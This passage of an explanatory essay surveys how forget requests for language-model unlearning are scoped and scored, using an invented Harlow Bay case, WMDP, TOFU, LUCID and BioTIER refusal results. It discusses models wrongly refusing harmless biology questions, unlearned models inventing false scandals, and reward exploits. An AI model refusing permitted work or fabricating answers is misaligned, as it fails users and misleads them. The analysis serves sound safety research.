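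Li and colleagues attribute the loss of related knowledge to the retain set, which was general Wikipedia text and so had little to show the model what to keep. They had also collected papers on ordinary biology, but CUT, their unlearning method, worked better when the retained text was unlike the forgotten text, since similar text could teach the model the forgotten material again. For the Challenger disaster, however, Peleg and colleagues found that closely matched pairs of examples helped. A plausible reason is that one can state that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch without teaching anything else about the disaster, whereas a paper on ordinary virology shares much of its content with a paper on dangerous virology.

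They wrote a test for chemistry but did not attempt unlearning. They were unsure whether the reduction in risk would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

### Rebuilding a capability from harmless parts

A model might also forget everything it was meant to and still work out hazardous information from what it retains. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A model that has forgotten how to exploit a security flaw may reconstruct the method from basic programming concepts, and one that has forgotten a particular chemical synthesis may work out how to make a harmful substance from other materials. The researchers consider privacy a more promising use of unlearning because the data to be removed is specific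 and identifiable.

This resembles the problem of deductive closure, except that the premises are now whole sciences and the rules of inference are whatever reasoning the model can do. It leads to a dilemma:

1. Making a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge together.
2. A capable model can combine whatever pieces it still holds.
3. For some weapons, ordinary chemistry, biology and medicine supply enough of the pieces.
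4. If the model keeps those pieces, nobody can guarantee that the capability has gone.
5. If it loses enough of them to block every route, doctors and students lose science they need.

So for those weapons, no forget request can deliver both the guarantee and the science.

One reply disputes premise 3 by suggesting that every route to a given weapon may include a specialised step with few peaceful uses, in which case the model need only forget that step. This is the minimum cut again, with facts weighted by their peaceful value instead of the model's confidence. Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to cybersecurity by writing questions about components used mainly for attack. This is a sensible way to choose what to remove, but it gives a guarantee only if the experts know every route, and Barez and colleagues expect new ones to emerge. They compare specifying a target to designing a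 reward for an AI system, which engineers have to revise whenever the system finds an unexpected way to exploit it.

Premise 2 is also open to doubt, because a model may know the pieces without being able to assemble them. Li and colleagues make this point about models that score well on their test. The point was fair for the models they studied in 2024, but it gets weaker as models get better at reasoning, so a scope of removal that was wide enough for one model may be too narrow for its successor.

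A more convincing reply is that forgetting need not guarantee that a model is useless to an attacker. Companies' thresholds require only that the model add little to what the attacker could do anyway. Ordinary chemistry is in every university library, so keeping it adds little in itself. But the model would then help mostly by selecting and combining facts, which it can do with facts the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without the hazardous text still used it well when it appeared in the prompt. Removing facts is a poor defence against this kind of help, which a developer would have to restrict directly.

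Developers can also give different people different models. Li and colleagues propose an unlearned model for the public and the full one for approved users, such as virologists. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training, so the developer can remove that part and have both versions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledge in a database that the model may consult only for trusted users. These methods reduce the harm in premise 5 for people with credentials, but they do little for a student or for a parent whose child has swallowed something.

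Removing hazardous knowledge can make a model less safe as well as less useful. Barez and colleagues point out that a model with no understanding of security flaws may fail to notice them in the code it writes.

### Forget sets written by experts and by machines

For WMDP, experts chose the forget set by selecting topics and then papers. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the experts with a language model that receives only the name of a domain, such as "biosecurity". The model lists ten subdomains. For each subdomain, it lists 20 points for each of four kinds of reader, from elementary school pupils to PhD students, and then writes five short textbook chapters on every point. The 20,000 longest sentences become the forget set.

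The table compares this set with the experts' set for biology, in percent. RR, like RMU, redirects the model's activations on forget examples.

| Model and method | Experts' set: WMDP | Experts' set: college biology | Experts' set: college medicine | Machine's set: WMDP | Machine's set: college biology | Machine's set: college medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 67.5 | 72.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 72.9 | 57.8 |
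| Mistral, RMU | 30.9 | 60.4 | 44.3 | 30.9 | 66.0 | 53.6 |
| Mistral, RR | 28.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 31.8 | 56.7 | 46.8 |
| Mistral, ELM | 32.3 | 46.3 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 39.8 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3, original | 71.0 | 74.3 | 63.0 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 27.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 49.2 | 72.7 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3, RR | 29.2 | 57.6 | 43.0 | 37.7 | 73.4 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 56.7 | 68.8 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 52.8 | 39.3 |

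Every altered model lost some accuracy in college biology and college medicine. The size of the loss is hard to predict from the WMDP score. RMU brought Mistral's WMDP score to 30.9% with either set, but its college medicine score fell by 13.5 points with the experts' set and 4.2 with the machine's. With RR on the same model, the machine's set did more harm.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their sets are comparable to the experts'. That is roughly right for their purpose, though the experts' set usually produced more forgetting. Zhu and colleagues chose each method's settings by a score that weights forgetting and general ability equally, so a loss in medicine hardly affected the choice.

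The bigger worry is that the name of a domain specifies a subject, whereas the government's request concerns a use. "Biosecurity" ordinarily means protection against biological threats, so a model asked to write a textbook on it will probably include vaccination and laboratory safety. Li and colleagues deliberately favoured offensive knowledge for removal, because forgetting safety procedures would hurt people with good intentions, but a one-word request loses that distinction.

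### Filtering the text before training

Developers can avoid the need for unlearning by keeping hazardous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. A language model extracted 6,178 terms from papers related to the WMDP questions, and the simplest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of those terms. A less strict version sent these documents to a classifier, which chose the ones to discard.

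In a test on labelled scientific papers, the list of terms caught 98% of the target documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were targets. That share fell to 44% when ordinary web pages were added to the test. The terms include "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which helps explain why the list catches harmless medical text. Used alone, the list removed 8.4% of all documents from the main phase of training.

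Filtering nevertheless lowered MMLU accuracy only slightly, from 44.9% to 43.2%, or to 43.9% when the classifier was used throughout. Accuracy fell more on the 868 biology questions that models could not guess from the options, from 43% to 35%. On a harder version that hides the other options, it fell from 36% to 24%, about the level of chance. The filtered models also withstood further training on 300 million tokens of the forbidden material, far more than models altered after training could.

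The test of harmless biology covers only high school and college biology. It leaves out virology and medical genetics because these overlap so much with WMDP. This avoids counting the same knowledge as both forgotten and kept, but doctors and students have the most to lose if a model forgets these fields. O'Brien and colleagues say they adopted WMDP as the target without trying to define the boundary between hazardous and harmless knowledge.

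The classifier's cut-off also affects which documents the filter removes. At the low cut-off that was mainly used, the filter removed about 5% of the documents in the final training phase, and at a cut-off of 0.5 it removed 2%. Neither percentage is based on a judgement about which documents would help an attacker.

Filtering whole documents can discard an entire news report because of one sensitive sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a substitute for the hazardous topic and biology as the neighbouring topic to keep. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth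 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They got slightly worse at biology but not at other sciences, and for the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens harmed biology less than filtering documents.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier removes text about a subject, whereas an ideal filter would remove text that makes a model more capable of harm. Their classifier may therefore miss influential passages that don't look medical and remove much medical-looking text that is harmless. They expect filtering to be hardest to get right for information with both good and bad uses, but they still consider it safer than current methods for altering finished models.

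*DETER* (2026) comes close to measuring the trade-off between preserving neighbouring knowledge and preventing relearning. It adds a penalty during training that discourages the model from learning medicine. Applying the penalty only to medical tokens harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than applying it to whole medical documents, but also made medicine easier to relearn. Errors in labelling the tokens may explain part of this weakness, so a better classifier might reduce the trade-off.

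### Targets that come with a reason and a reply

None of these approaches gives the model an explanation of why a question is off limits. Liao and colleagues use a strong reasoning model to write, for each forget example, an explanation of whether the request falls within the scope of unlearning and a suitable reply. They then train the target model to imitate both, and use a variant of gradient ascent to weaken what it had memorised. They call this a reasoning-based unlearning target, which must specify both the scope and the reply.

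The researchers developed the new method in response to failures on the WMDP biology questions. A model unlearned with NPO produced nonsense when asked one question in English but gave the answer in Spanish. Gradient difference erased answers the model should have kept along with those it should have forgotten. In their tests, the new method removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved more of the rest than these methods did.

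Specifying how the model should reply matters a great deal for a question like Q6. A nurse who reads "I can't help with that" knows to ring a poison centre. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent, false answers to health questions, which could do more harm than a refusal or gibberish.

People can also dispute a written reason. For the question about bacterial secretion, the reason would have to connect the structure to a weapon, and a microbiologist could see at once if the connection was far-fetched. The approach still has the weakness that Q3 exposed in Liao and colleagues' definition of scope, because writing a reason for each question separately would miss a series of small questions whose answers together would show how to make a weapon.

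### How to treat exposure and how to make the agent

The model should still answer Q6, which is about how doctors treat exposure to the agent. The answer could help an attacker slightly, since the threat chain described earlier includes personal protection. But treatments are normally in medical references, so the model adds little to an attacker's chances, while a refusal could delay treatment for someone who has been poisoned. The main risk is that a careless method will remove this knowledge along with the hazardous material. A page about treatment names the agent and contains a lot of toxicology, so a filter based on subject matter could easily remove it.

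Q7, how to make the agent, is the core of the request. The model can still safely say that the agent is toxic and that the law restricts its production, but it should withhold anything that would help someone produce it.

The harder problem is a user who splits Q7 into a dozen questions about ordinary laboratory chemistry. Labelling each of them "forget" would stop the model from helping any student with chemistry, and Li and colleagues were not convinced that even their much narrower chemistry questions were worth unlearning. It seems better to keep the general chemistry, remove specialised details that have little peaceful use, and have the system refuse when a conversation is plainly heading towards production. Refusal suppresses the remaining knowledge without removing it, so it protects only a hosted model.

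Some questions fall between the two, such as "How long does the agent stay dangerous on a surface?" A clean-up crew needs the answer to know when a room is safe, but an attacker could use it to plan. An expert labelling this question would have to judge how much the answer adds to what is already public, because the topic alone doesn't determine the label. Two competent experts could reasonably disagree.

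## The same questions under three specifications

A developer could receive several different forget requests about the same model. Suppose three concern Harlow Bay:

- Privacy: Varga asks that the model stop revealing that the police investigated her.
- Entity: she asks that it forget her altogether.
- Hazard: a government asks that it stop helping anyone make the agent.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call requests like these "policy-defined" because someone has to choose what they cover, and no set of training documents determines that choice. A request to forget bomb-making might cover only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of chemistry as well. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely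 specified set of training data. None of the three Harlow Bay requests specifies any data, so none would count as machine unlearning under that definition.

### Labels for the eight questions

The labels below are illustrative and are not legal findings. An asterisk marks a contested label, and the last column shows how a hypothetical model behaves after unlearning.

| Question | Privacy | Entity | Hazard | Invented model |
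|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1. Did the police investigate Varga? | Forget | Forget | Keep | Refuses |
| Q2. Which chemist did the police question? | Forget | Forget | Keep | Answers |
| Q3. Who worked the night shift? | Forget* | Forget | Keep | Answers |
| Q4. Where did Varga study? | Keep | Forget | Keep | Refuses |
| Q5. What happened at Harlow Bay? | Keep | Keep* | Keep | Answers |
| Q6. How do doctors treat exposure? | Keep | Keep | Keep* | Answers |
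| Q7. How does one make the agent? | Keep | Keep | Forget | Refuses |
| Q8. Which orchestra does the violinist play in? | Keep | Keep | Keep | Answers |

Under the privacy request, Q1 asks for the target directly and Q2 asks for it through a description. The GDPR's *General provisions* cover people identified either way, which supports giving both questions the same label. Q3 is contested because the roster reveals the investigation only to someone who also knows that the police investigated the whole shift. "Forget" here applies only to Varga's name, so a model that listed only her colleagues would comply. A developer who wanted to keep the full roster could reply that she never asked the model to forget where she worked.

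*FAME* (2025) observes that people may want a model to forget their contact details or employment history but keep other facts about them. Most benchmarks still test whether a model can forget a whole entity, because it is hard to write questions that isolate one fact without overlapping others.

The entity request adds Q4. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) defines the forget set for an entity as all the facts associated with it, which doesn't settle whether to forget a fact that is also associated with another entity. Q5 is contested for a similar reason. The model should still describe the accident, but it may have to leave out her name if it mentions her. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) raises the same doubt about forgetting Harry Potter, which could cover only the character's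 name or also his family and friends.

The hazard request covers only Q7. Q6 is contested because knowing how to treat exposure could help someone work with the agent. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models refuse the right biology questions, offers a way to decide by sorting questions into three sets: those a model should refuse to general users because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should never refuse. The last set deliberately includes high-level or commonly known information about risky topics. A general question about treatment fits there, so "keep" seems right for Q6.

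The label on a question in the set for verified researchers depends on who is asking, so the scope function $s(q)$ would need a second argument, $s(q, u)$, where $u$ is the kind of user. Changing the parameters of a single shared model cannot meet this specification by itself. The developer also needs some form of access control.

### One model, five scores

Assume that the original model answered all eight questions correctly, and that the altered model still answers five of them in full, including Varga's name in the roster. Its scores are:

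- Privacy: the model should refuse Q1, Q2 and Q3 but answers Q2 and Q3, so under-forgetting is 2/3. It should answer the other five but refuses Q4 and Q7, so over-forgetting is 2/5.
- Privacy with Q3 left out of scope: the model should refuse Q1 and Q2 but answers Q2, which gives 1/2. It refuses Q4 and Q7 out of six questions to keep, which gives 2/6, or 1/3.
- Privacy limited to questions that contain her name: only Q1 both names her and asks about the investigation. The model refuses it, which gives 0/1. It refuses Q4 and Q7 out of seven, which gives 2/7.
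- Entity: the model answers Q2 and Q3 out of four questions to forget, which gives 2/4. Of the four to keep, it refuses only Q7, which gives 1/4.
- Hazard: the model refuses Q7, which gives 0/1. It refuses Q1 and Q4 out of the seven to keep, which gives 2/7.

Under the privacy request alone, the same model's under-forgetting rate ranges from zero to two thirds. The rate is zero under the name-query rule copied from search engines, which does not count naming Varga in reply to Q2 as a failure.

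The name-limited privacy score and the hazard score are also identical, but they reflect different mistakes. The model wrongly refuses Q4 and Q7 under the name-limited privacy specification, and Q1 and Q4 under the hazard specification. Readers therefore can't tell which questions it wrongly refused if the two scores are published without the labels.

Under the privacy and entity scores, a model's refusal to explain how to make a toxic agent counts as wrong, which is odd. "Keep" means only that this forgetting request gives no reason to refuse, and another request may give one. If all three requests apply at once, the model should refuse Q1 to Q4 and Q7. It answers all three of the remaining questions, so its over-forgetting rate is zero, though it also still answers two of the five it should refuse. A developer who has carried out several requests should combine their scopes before counting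 wrong refusals.

The invented model refuses questions that name Varga and ask about her, but answers those that lead to her indirectly. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, found a similar pattern in models that process both images and text. They trained the models on 60 invented people, tried to make them forget five of those people, and tested them on questions that had not appeared in training. For some questions, the models had to give a detail about a person, as in Q1 and Q4. For others, they had to identify a person from a detail or record, as in Q2, or combine clues about relationships, which is closest to Q3.

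One method lowered a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the forgotten people from 99% to 45% when questions asked for details, and from 70% to 49% when they asked who someone was. On questions that combined clues, accuracy rose from 71% to 76%. Sun and colleagues see such rises as a sign that reducing one risk can increase another. But this rise is about two questions out of 45, so the safer conclusion is that the method had no effect on those questions. It would still fail an entity request, and a privacy request that covers Q3.

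### Where the requests differ

The privacy request covers one fact about a person, the entity request covers the whole person, and the hazard request covers a capability. A ninth question, "What did Varga's thesis report about making the agent?", should get a different answer under each. Under the privacy request, the model may answer in full, since the thesis has nothing to do with the investigation. Under the entity request, it may explain the chemistry but should no longer connect the thesis with Varga. Under the hazard request, it may confirm that she wrote the thesis but should not explain how to make the agent.

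The people who decide also differ. In their survey, Xu and colleagues distinguish the person who submits a request, the party that authorises it and the operator who carries it out. In a privacy case, Varga submits the request and the developer usually decides first, though a regulator or court can overrule it. The developer may not start from a neutral position, since a search engine in its place would have to justify keeping the link. No one has settled authority over an entity request. If Varga relies on data protection law, the same people decide, but if the developer offers deletion as a courtesy, it can set the limits of the deletion itself.

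Developers and governments depend on experts to judge hazards. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 *BioTIER* prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. Such specialists are well placed to judge what an answer would help someone do, but they have no special authority over how much risk to accept. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), another test of refusals in biology, describes that choice as "a sliding scale set by human values and governance norms".

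Under-forgetting and over-forgetting also cause different harms. If the model reveals the investigation, Varga bears nearly all the harm and cannot undo it, while a wrong refusal of Q5 slightly inconveniences many people. The entity score counts all leaks equally, although an answer to Q1 might lose Varga a job and an answer to Q4 probably just repeats her staff page. Wrong refusals under an entity request can also hurt particular people, such as her husband or the violinist.

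Let a leak cost $a$ and a wrong refusal $b$. Under the privacy labels, the invented model costs $2a + 2b$, and a model that refuses all eight questions costs $5b$. Refusing everything is therefore better whenever

$$5b < 2a + 2b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a > 1.5b.$$

Under the hazard labels, the invented model leaks nothing and has a penalty of $2b$, while refusing everything has a penalty of $7b$, so blanket refusal is never better. The figure of 1.5 illustrates how a test with few harmless questions can give a useless model a good score, but it is not a guide for developers, because eight hand-picked questions do not reflect what users ask.

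In real data on hazards, too, the better choice depends on what users ask. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models in 2026, measuring refusal rather than unlearning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts it should refuse, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of those it should answer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.5% and 78.7%. Sonnet therefore answered 0.9 percentage points fewer of the dangerous prompts than Opus, but wrongly refused 2.4 points more of the harmless ones. If users asked equal numbers of dangerous and harmless questions, Sonnet would be preferable only if a dangerous answer did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If they asked a thousand harmless questions for every dangerous one, a dangerous answer would have to do about 2,700 times as much harm.

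A large enough catastrophe could justify even that ratio. The ratio also overstates the burden on ordinary biology, because the two models' wrong refusals were mostly on questions near the boundary. The trade-off between the two errors isn't fixed, either. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its rate of correct refusals had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless questions had changed by no more than about two points.

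The public interest can override a privacy request. *Search engine delisting* (2026), an EDPB factsheet for search companies, gives examples of both outcomes. A search engine may refuse to delist an article about a recent corruption scandal involving a high-ranking official's office, but it should delist a company directory that still names someone who left ten years ago. Varga's case is much closer to the former employee's, though the accident remains a matter of public concern.

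An entity request is harder to accept or reject as a whole, because the exceptions in Article 17 apply only to the extent that the processing is necessary. If Varga became a government minister, the public might have a strong interest in the investigation but none in her home address, so her request would require a separate decision about each fact. With the hazard request, the public interest is the reason both for forgetting Q7 and for keeping Q6, and there is no separate private claim for it to override. Whoever draws up the scope therefore has to weigh forgetting against keeping at that stage.

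### Writing a request that someone can test

Xu and colleagues would have a request record who authorised it and how long the forgetting must last, and they require evaluators to set the pass marks before judging the results. To label the questions, an evaluator also needs the following five items:

- **Target.** The request should describe what the model must forget, as well as giving examples. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that an incomplete set of examples does not uniquely specify the behaviour to remove. Varga's target might read "that the police investigated Elena Varga, a chemist at Harlow Bay, over the 2011 release", which also excludes her namesake.
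- **Forms of wording.** The request should say whether it covers reversed questions, descriptions that omit the name, and other languages. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tests requests that apply in every language, but also requests that apply in only one, where the model must still answer the same question in the others. For hazards, a list of forbidden words is a poor substitute. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that models may refuse a routine task containing a flagged keyword but miss a danger hidden in a protein structure file.
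- **Inferences covered.** The request should identify the supporting facts that the model must also forget, and what users are likely to know already. Varga could ask the model to leave her out of the roster but let it keep the fact that the police investigated the whole shift. This would settle the label for Q3.
- **Protected context.** The request should name the closest things that must survive. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* does this with the ceremonies of an event: if the model must forget the opening ceremony, it should still answer questions about the closing one. Varga's list would include her education, the history of the accident and the violinist. The government's list would include medical treatment.
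- **Reply expected.** The request should say whether the model must refuse, leave out a name or respond as a retrained reference model would. Yoon and colleagues note that a retrained model may still give the answer if it learned it from other documents, or may invent one. When Peleg and colleagues made a Llama model forget four topics in turn, gradient difference left it answering 84% of the forget questions with gibberish. Asked indirectly about Britney Spears, two of the altered models replied with invented scandals. If Varga's request asked only that the model not state the true fact, a false report that the police had charged her would pass.

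## How evaluators decide the boundary cases

Users will ask questions that Varga never thought of, however carefully she writes her request, and an evaluator still needs a standard for the right answer to each. In published tests, that standard comes from retrained models, overlaps between texts, measures of distance, people, and other language models. Most of these sources depend on an earlier decision about scope.

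### A model that never saw the data

The usual standard is the retrained reference model. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, state the criterion formally. Let $f_u$ be the unlearned model, $f_r$ a model trained without the forget set $D_f$, and $D_p$ a set of paraphrases of the forget questions. Unlearning succeeds if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(f_u(x))]}{\mathbb{E}[m(f_r(x))]} \approx 1 \quad\text{for } x \in D_f \cup D_p$$

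where $m$ measures the model's output, for example by its overlap with the correct answer.

The criterion rightly requires equal scores rather than the lowest possible score. Maini and colleagues found that a Llama model scored 0.36 on questions about TOFU's invented authors before it was trained on any text about them, on a measure where 1 means that the reply contains the whole correct answer. Some of that overlap probably comes from words already in the question. Some may come from informed guessing, because GPT-4 chose each author's name to fit a place and year of birth. A model that scores zero therefore doesn't behave like one that was never trained on text about these authors. Yet UGBench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built on their criterion, treats lower overlap on forgotten questions as better, without limit.

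A ratio of averages can also hide leaks. Suppose the reference model scores 0.36 on each of 100 questions. An altered model that answers 36 of them perfectly and scores zero on the other 64 has the same average, so the ratio is 1 even though the altered model has leaked 36 answers.

TOFU avoids this by comparing whole distributions. For each forgotten question $q$, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio:

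$$R(q) = \frac{p(w_1) + p(w_2) + p(w_3) + p(w_4) + p(w_5)}{5\,p(c)}$$

Here $c$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, $w_1$ to $w_5$ are five false answers written in the same style, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives an answer to $q$, corrected for the answer's length. A ratio near 0 means that the model strongly prefers the truth, and a ratio near 1 means that it has little preference. They then collect the ratios from the altered model and the reference model and apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

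$$D = \sup_t \big|F_u(t) - F_r(t)\big|$$

TOFU calls the p-value of this test "forget quality". A low value is evidence that the two models differ, and 0.05 is the conventional pass mark. When TOFU compared a model trained on all the authors with one that had never seen the 10% to be forgotten, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$, so the test can clearly detect knowledge of the authors. None of the four unlearning methods TOFU tested reached 0.05 when the model had to forget only two authors.

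A high p-value is weaker evidence than a low one because it means only that the test found no difference, and the test finds differences more easily when it has more questions. With $n$ questions, the gap has to exceed roughly $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ before the p-value drops below 0.05. The threshold is about 0.30 for the 40 questions about two authors and 0.10 for the 400 questions about twenty, so the same imperfect model could pass the small test and fail the large one. *TULIP* (2026) still uses this comparison, including on 20 questions about a single sales contract, where a gap of up to about 0.43 would pass.

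*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality also changes significantly when the evaluator replaces the original answers with paraphrases.

*KUDA* (2026) requires a truth ratio of about 1, meaning that the model should assign similar probabilities to the correct answer and the false ones. This criterion needs no reference model, so it avoids retraining, but it can require the model to do worse than someone who had never heard of the topic. A person who did not know an author could still guess the author's birthplace from the name with better than chance accuracy.

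### What to leave out of training

A reference model for TOFU takes little compute to train, because researchers only have to fine-tune an existing model on 180 authors instead of 200. The benchmark also supplies the forget set. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right data to forget is a major challenge in practice and that TOFU doesn't test it.

Bogen and colleagues object that, outside such a benchmark, somebody has to decide what to leave out before training the reference model. They describe the trade-offs involved as "difficult, if not arbitrary". In Q3, for example, one engineer might retrain without the newspaper story that calls Varga a suspect, while another also removes the night-shift roster. When asked who worked that night, the first engineer's model includes her name and the second's probably doesn't. Each model is a correct reference for the documents its engineer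 removed, so neither can be used to determine whether the roster should have been removed. An evaluator who compares an altered model with one of them is only applying that engineer's decision.

The reference model may also reveal what the request was meant to hide. In one example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer retrains a model without any data about a particular person, but the model still learns from data about similar people. When a user supplies the person's address and demographic details, the model infers something about their health. By the reference standard this is a perfect result, because the developer removed all the data about that person. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about a deleted phone number, which a model may still generate because it has learned the format of phone numbers.

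The retrained model is a good way to determine what difference a given set of documents made. But Varga's request names a fact rather than a set of documents, so a model that matches the retrained one could still fail to satisfy it.

### Facts that appear in both texts

Evaluators can also try to label each question by which documents contain its answer. MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and Harry Potter texts, gives the model one body of text to forget and an overlapping one to keep. If both mention that the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland in 1472, it is acceptable for the model to still give this date after unlearning, but a simple test counts the answer as a failure.

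Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, try to remove such questions with a system called LUCID. It converts each body of text into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and deletes every fact in the forget graph that has an exact match in the retain graph. A language model then writes roughly four questions on each remaining fact.

About a third of the facts were removed, leaving 16,912 of 24,763 in the news collection and 27,254 of 41,123 in the books. MUSE's own questions covered 2,922 facts from the books, and only 473 of these remained, so most of what those questions tested was also in the text the model was supposed to keep.

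When Jiang and colleagues removed overlapping facts from the test on the news collection, the number of questions that altered models still answered fell by 71–73% if only replies containing the whole reference answer counted, and by 58–59% if a classifier judged the meaning. These figures exaggerate the effect, because the test itself shrank by 45%, from 126,224 questions to 69,609. For a model unlearned with task vectors, the share of questions answered fell from 14% to 7% on the first measure and from 46% to 34% on the second, which is still a large difference. Jiang and colleagues write that overlap may lead evaluators to overestimate unlearning, but in their results it made unlearning look less effective than it was, because answering a forget question counts as a failure.

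LUCID can mislabel facts because it extracts them inaccurately or matches them wrongly. People checked 100 passages from each collection and found that only 76% of the facts extracted from the news and 61% of those from the books were accurate. Exact matching also misses a fact that the two texts state differently. If one text has "Elena Varga" and the other "Dr Varga", the program may treat them as two people, and the test then penalises the model for an answer that should be allowed. Exact matching can also pair identical entries that mean different things in context. Jiang and colleagues therefore call the matching step an approximation.

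Even a complete and accurate graph would give Varga the wrong label. If a second newspaper reported the investigation and its story was in the retain text, LUCID would delete the investigation from the test, and the model could answer Q1 without penalty. The overlap proves that the developer kept a document containing the fact, but not that she agreed to keep the fact itself. LUCID also checks only for identical facts, so it misses the premises that a minimal deep unlearning set would include.

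### Distances that people recognise

Rinberg and colleagues checked the distance measure in RippleBench, the benchmark behind the ripple-effect curves, against human judgement. They collected more than 5,200 responses from 61 paid workers across four experiments, one of which tested whether workers could answer the generated questions from the facts supplied. About 1,350 of the responses concern distance.

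In the distance experiment, workers saw a topic and two of its Wikipedia neighbours and chose the one more closely related to the topic. When one neighbour was among the ten closest articles and the other ranked far lower, 85–97% of the answers matched the ranking. When both ranked far down, the answers were no better than chance. Across all pairs, workers matched the ranking 43% of the time for everyday topics and 62% for biology topics, largely because many said the two were equally related or that they didn't know. Without those replies, the figures rise to about 71% and 81%.

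Rinberg and colleagues reasonably conclude that broad bands of distance are meaningful but exact ranks are not. This is little help with boundary cases, which tend to lie close to the target and to one another. Workers were especially likely to opt out when the two articles came from neighbouring bands.

A more basic limit is that the workers judged which topics are related, but not what a model should forget. Most people would probably say the accident at Harlow Bay is more closely related to the police investigation than Varga's shift that night is. Yet the model should describe the accident and may have to withhold the shift. The study therefore validates the measure of distance between topics but doesn't establish which questions a request to forget should cover. To test that, researchers would have to show workers the request along with a question and ask whether the model should still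 answer it.

### How far people agree

It is hard to find studies of how often people agree on whether a request to forget a topic covers a boundary question. TOFU, LUCID, RippleBench and SUITE appear to have no published figure for this. The specialists who wrote the BioTIER prompts had to agree on a single label for each one, so the labels don't show how much they disagreed at first.

The nearest evidence comes from a small user study by Peleg and colleagues on two other tasks. Fourteen people judged whether models' replies were gibberish and which of two replies was better. Three people judged most items, and they were unanimous on 95.9% of these in the gibberish task but only 54.1% in the comparison. Scope labels probably resemble the comparison more, since a reader has to weigh several considerations rather than spot an obvious feature. This guess would be easy to test.

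Evaluators who measure agreement between reviewers should report it separately for the boundary cases. Suppose two reviewers label 100 questions and agree on all 80 easy ones but only 10 of the 20 boundary cases. Their overall agreement is 90%, but their agreement on the boundary cases is 50%, which is what two people would average if they chose between "forget" and "keep" by tossing coins.

If reviewers still disagree about a question after discussing it, "undecided" is the accurate label. The requester can use these questions to see which part of the request needs rewriting.

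### Language models as judges

People can't read tens of thousands of replies after every experiment, so evaluators usually have a language model decide whether a reply reveals the forgotten fact. The model's reliability depends on the task. In Peleg and colleagues' study, the model and the human raters disagreed on only 4 of 278 replies when spotting gibberish. When the model had to pick the better of two replies, swapping their order changed its verdict in 55.3% of cases, excluding pairs it called a tie both times. Peleg and colleagues therefore count a win only if the model picks the same reply in both orders.

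The definition of "reveals" can matter more than the choice of judge. Jiang and colleagues applied two definitions to the same model, unlearned by gradient ascent, and the same news questions. They counted 3,702 failures by looking for the whole reference answer in the reply, and 21,650 by asking a classifier whether the reply and the reference answer had the same meaning. With one version of NPO, failures on MUSE's own questions about the books fell from 25 to 0 by the first definition but rose from 15 to 34 by the second.

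A judge also needs to know the scope of the forgetting. Suppose an evaluator gives it a list of people who worked the night shift and asks whether the police investigation of Varga appears in it. The correct answer is no, so the judge will miss the leak unless someone has told it that her name on the list counts as one.

### What the model knew beforehand

The LUCID news test shows why an evaluator should leave out questions that the model could not answer before unlearning. The unaltered model gave the full reference answer to only 4,688 of the 69,609 questions. Gradient ascent reduced that number by about a fifth, to 3,702, and task vectors raised it slightly, to 4,853. An evaluator who counted all the questions would see that the model answered only 5.3% in full after gradient ascent, and could mistake that for thorough forgetting.

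Evaluators should also check whether the original model could answer the questions that the unlearned model is expected to answer. Otherwise, they could blame unlearning for gaps that were always there. The check is easy to run because the developer still has the original model, but it is harder to decide how many wordings of each question to try. A model may fail one wording and answer another, so an evaluator who asks once before unlearning and fifty times afterwards could find facts that the model seemed not to know at first.

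### Which reply counts as correct

Suppose the evaluator has labelled Q1 "forget" and the original model could answer it correctly. The altered model might now refuse, reply "I don't know", or answer as a model never trained on text about Varga would. Which reply it gives affects both Varga and the score.

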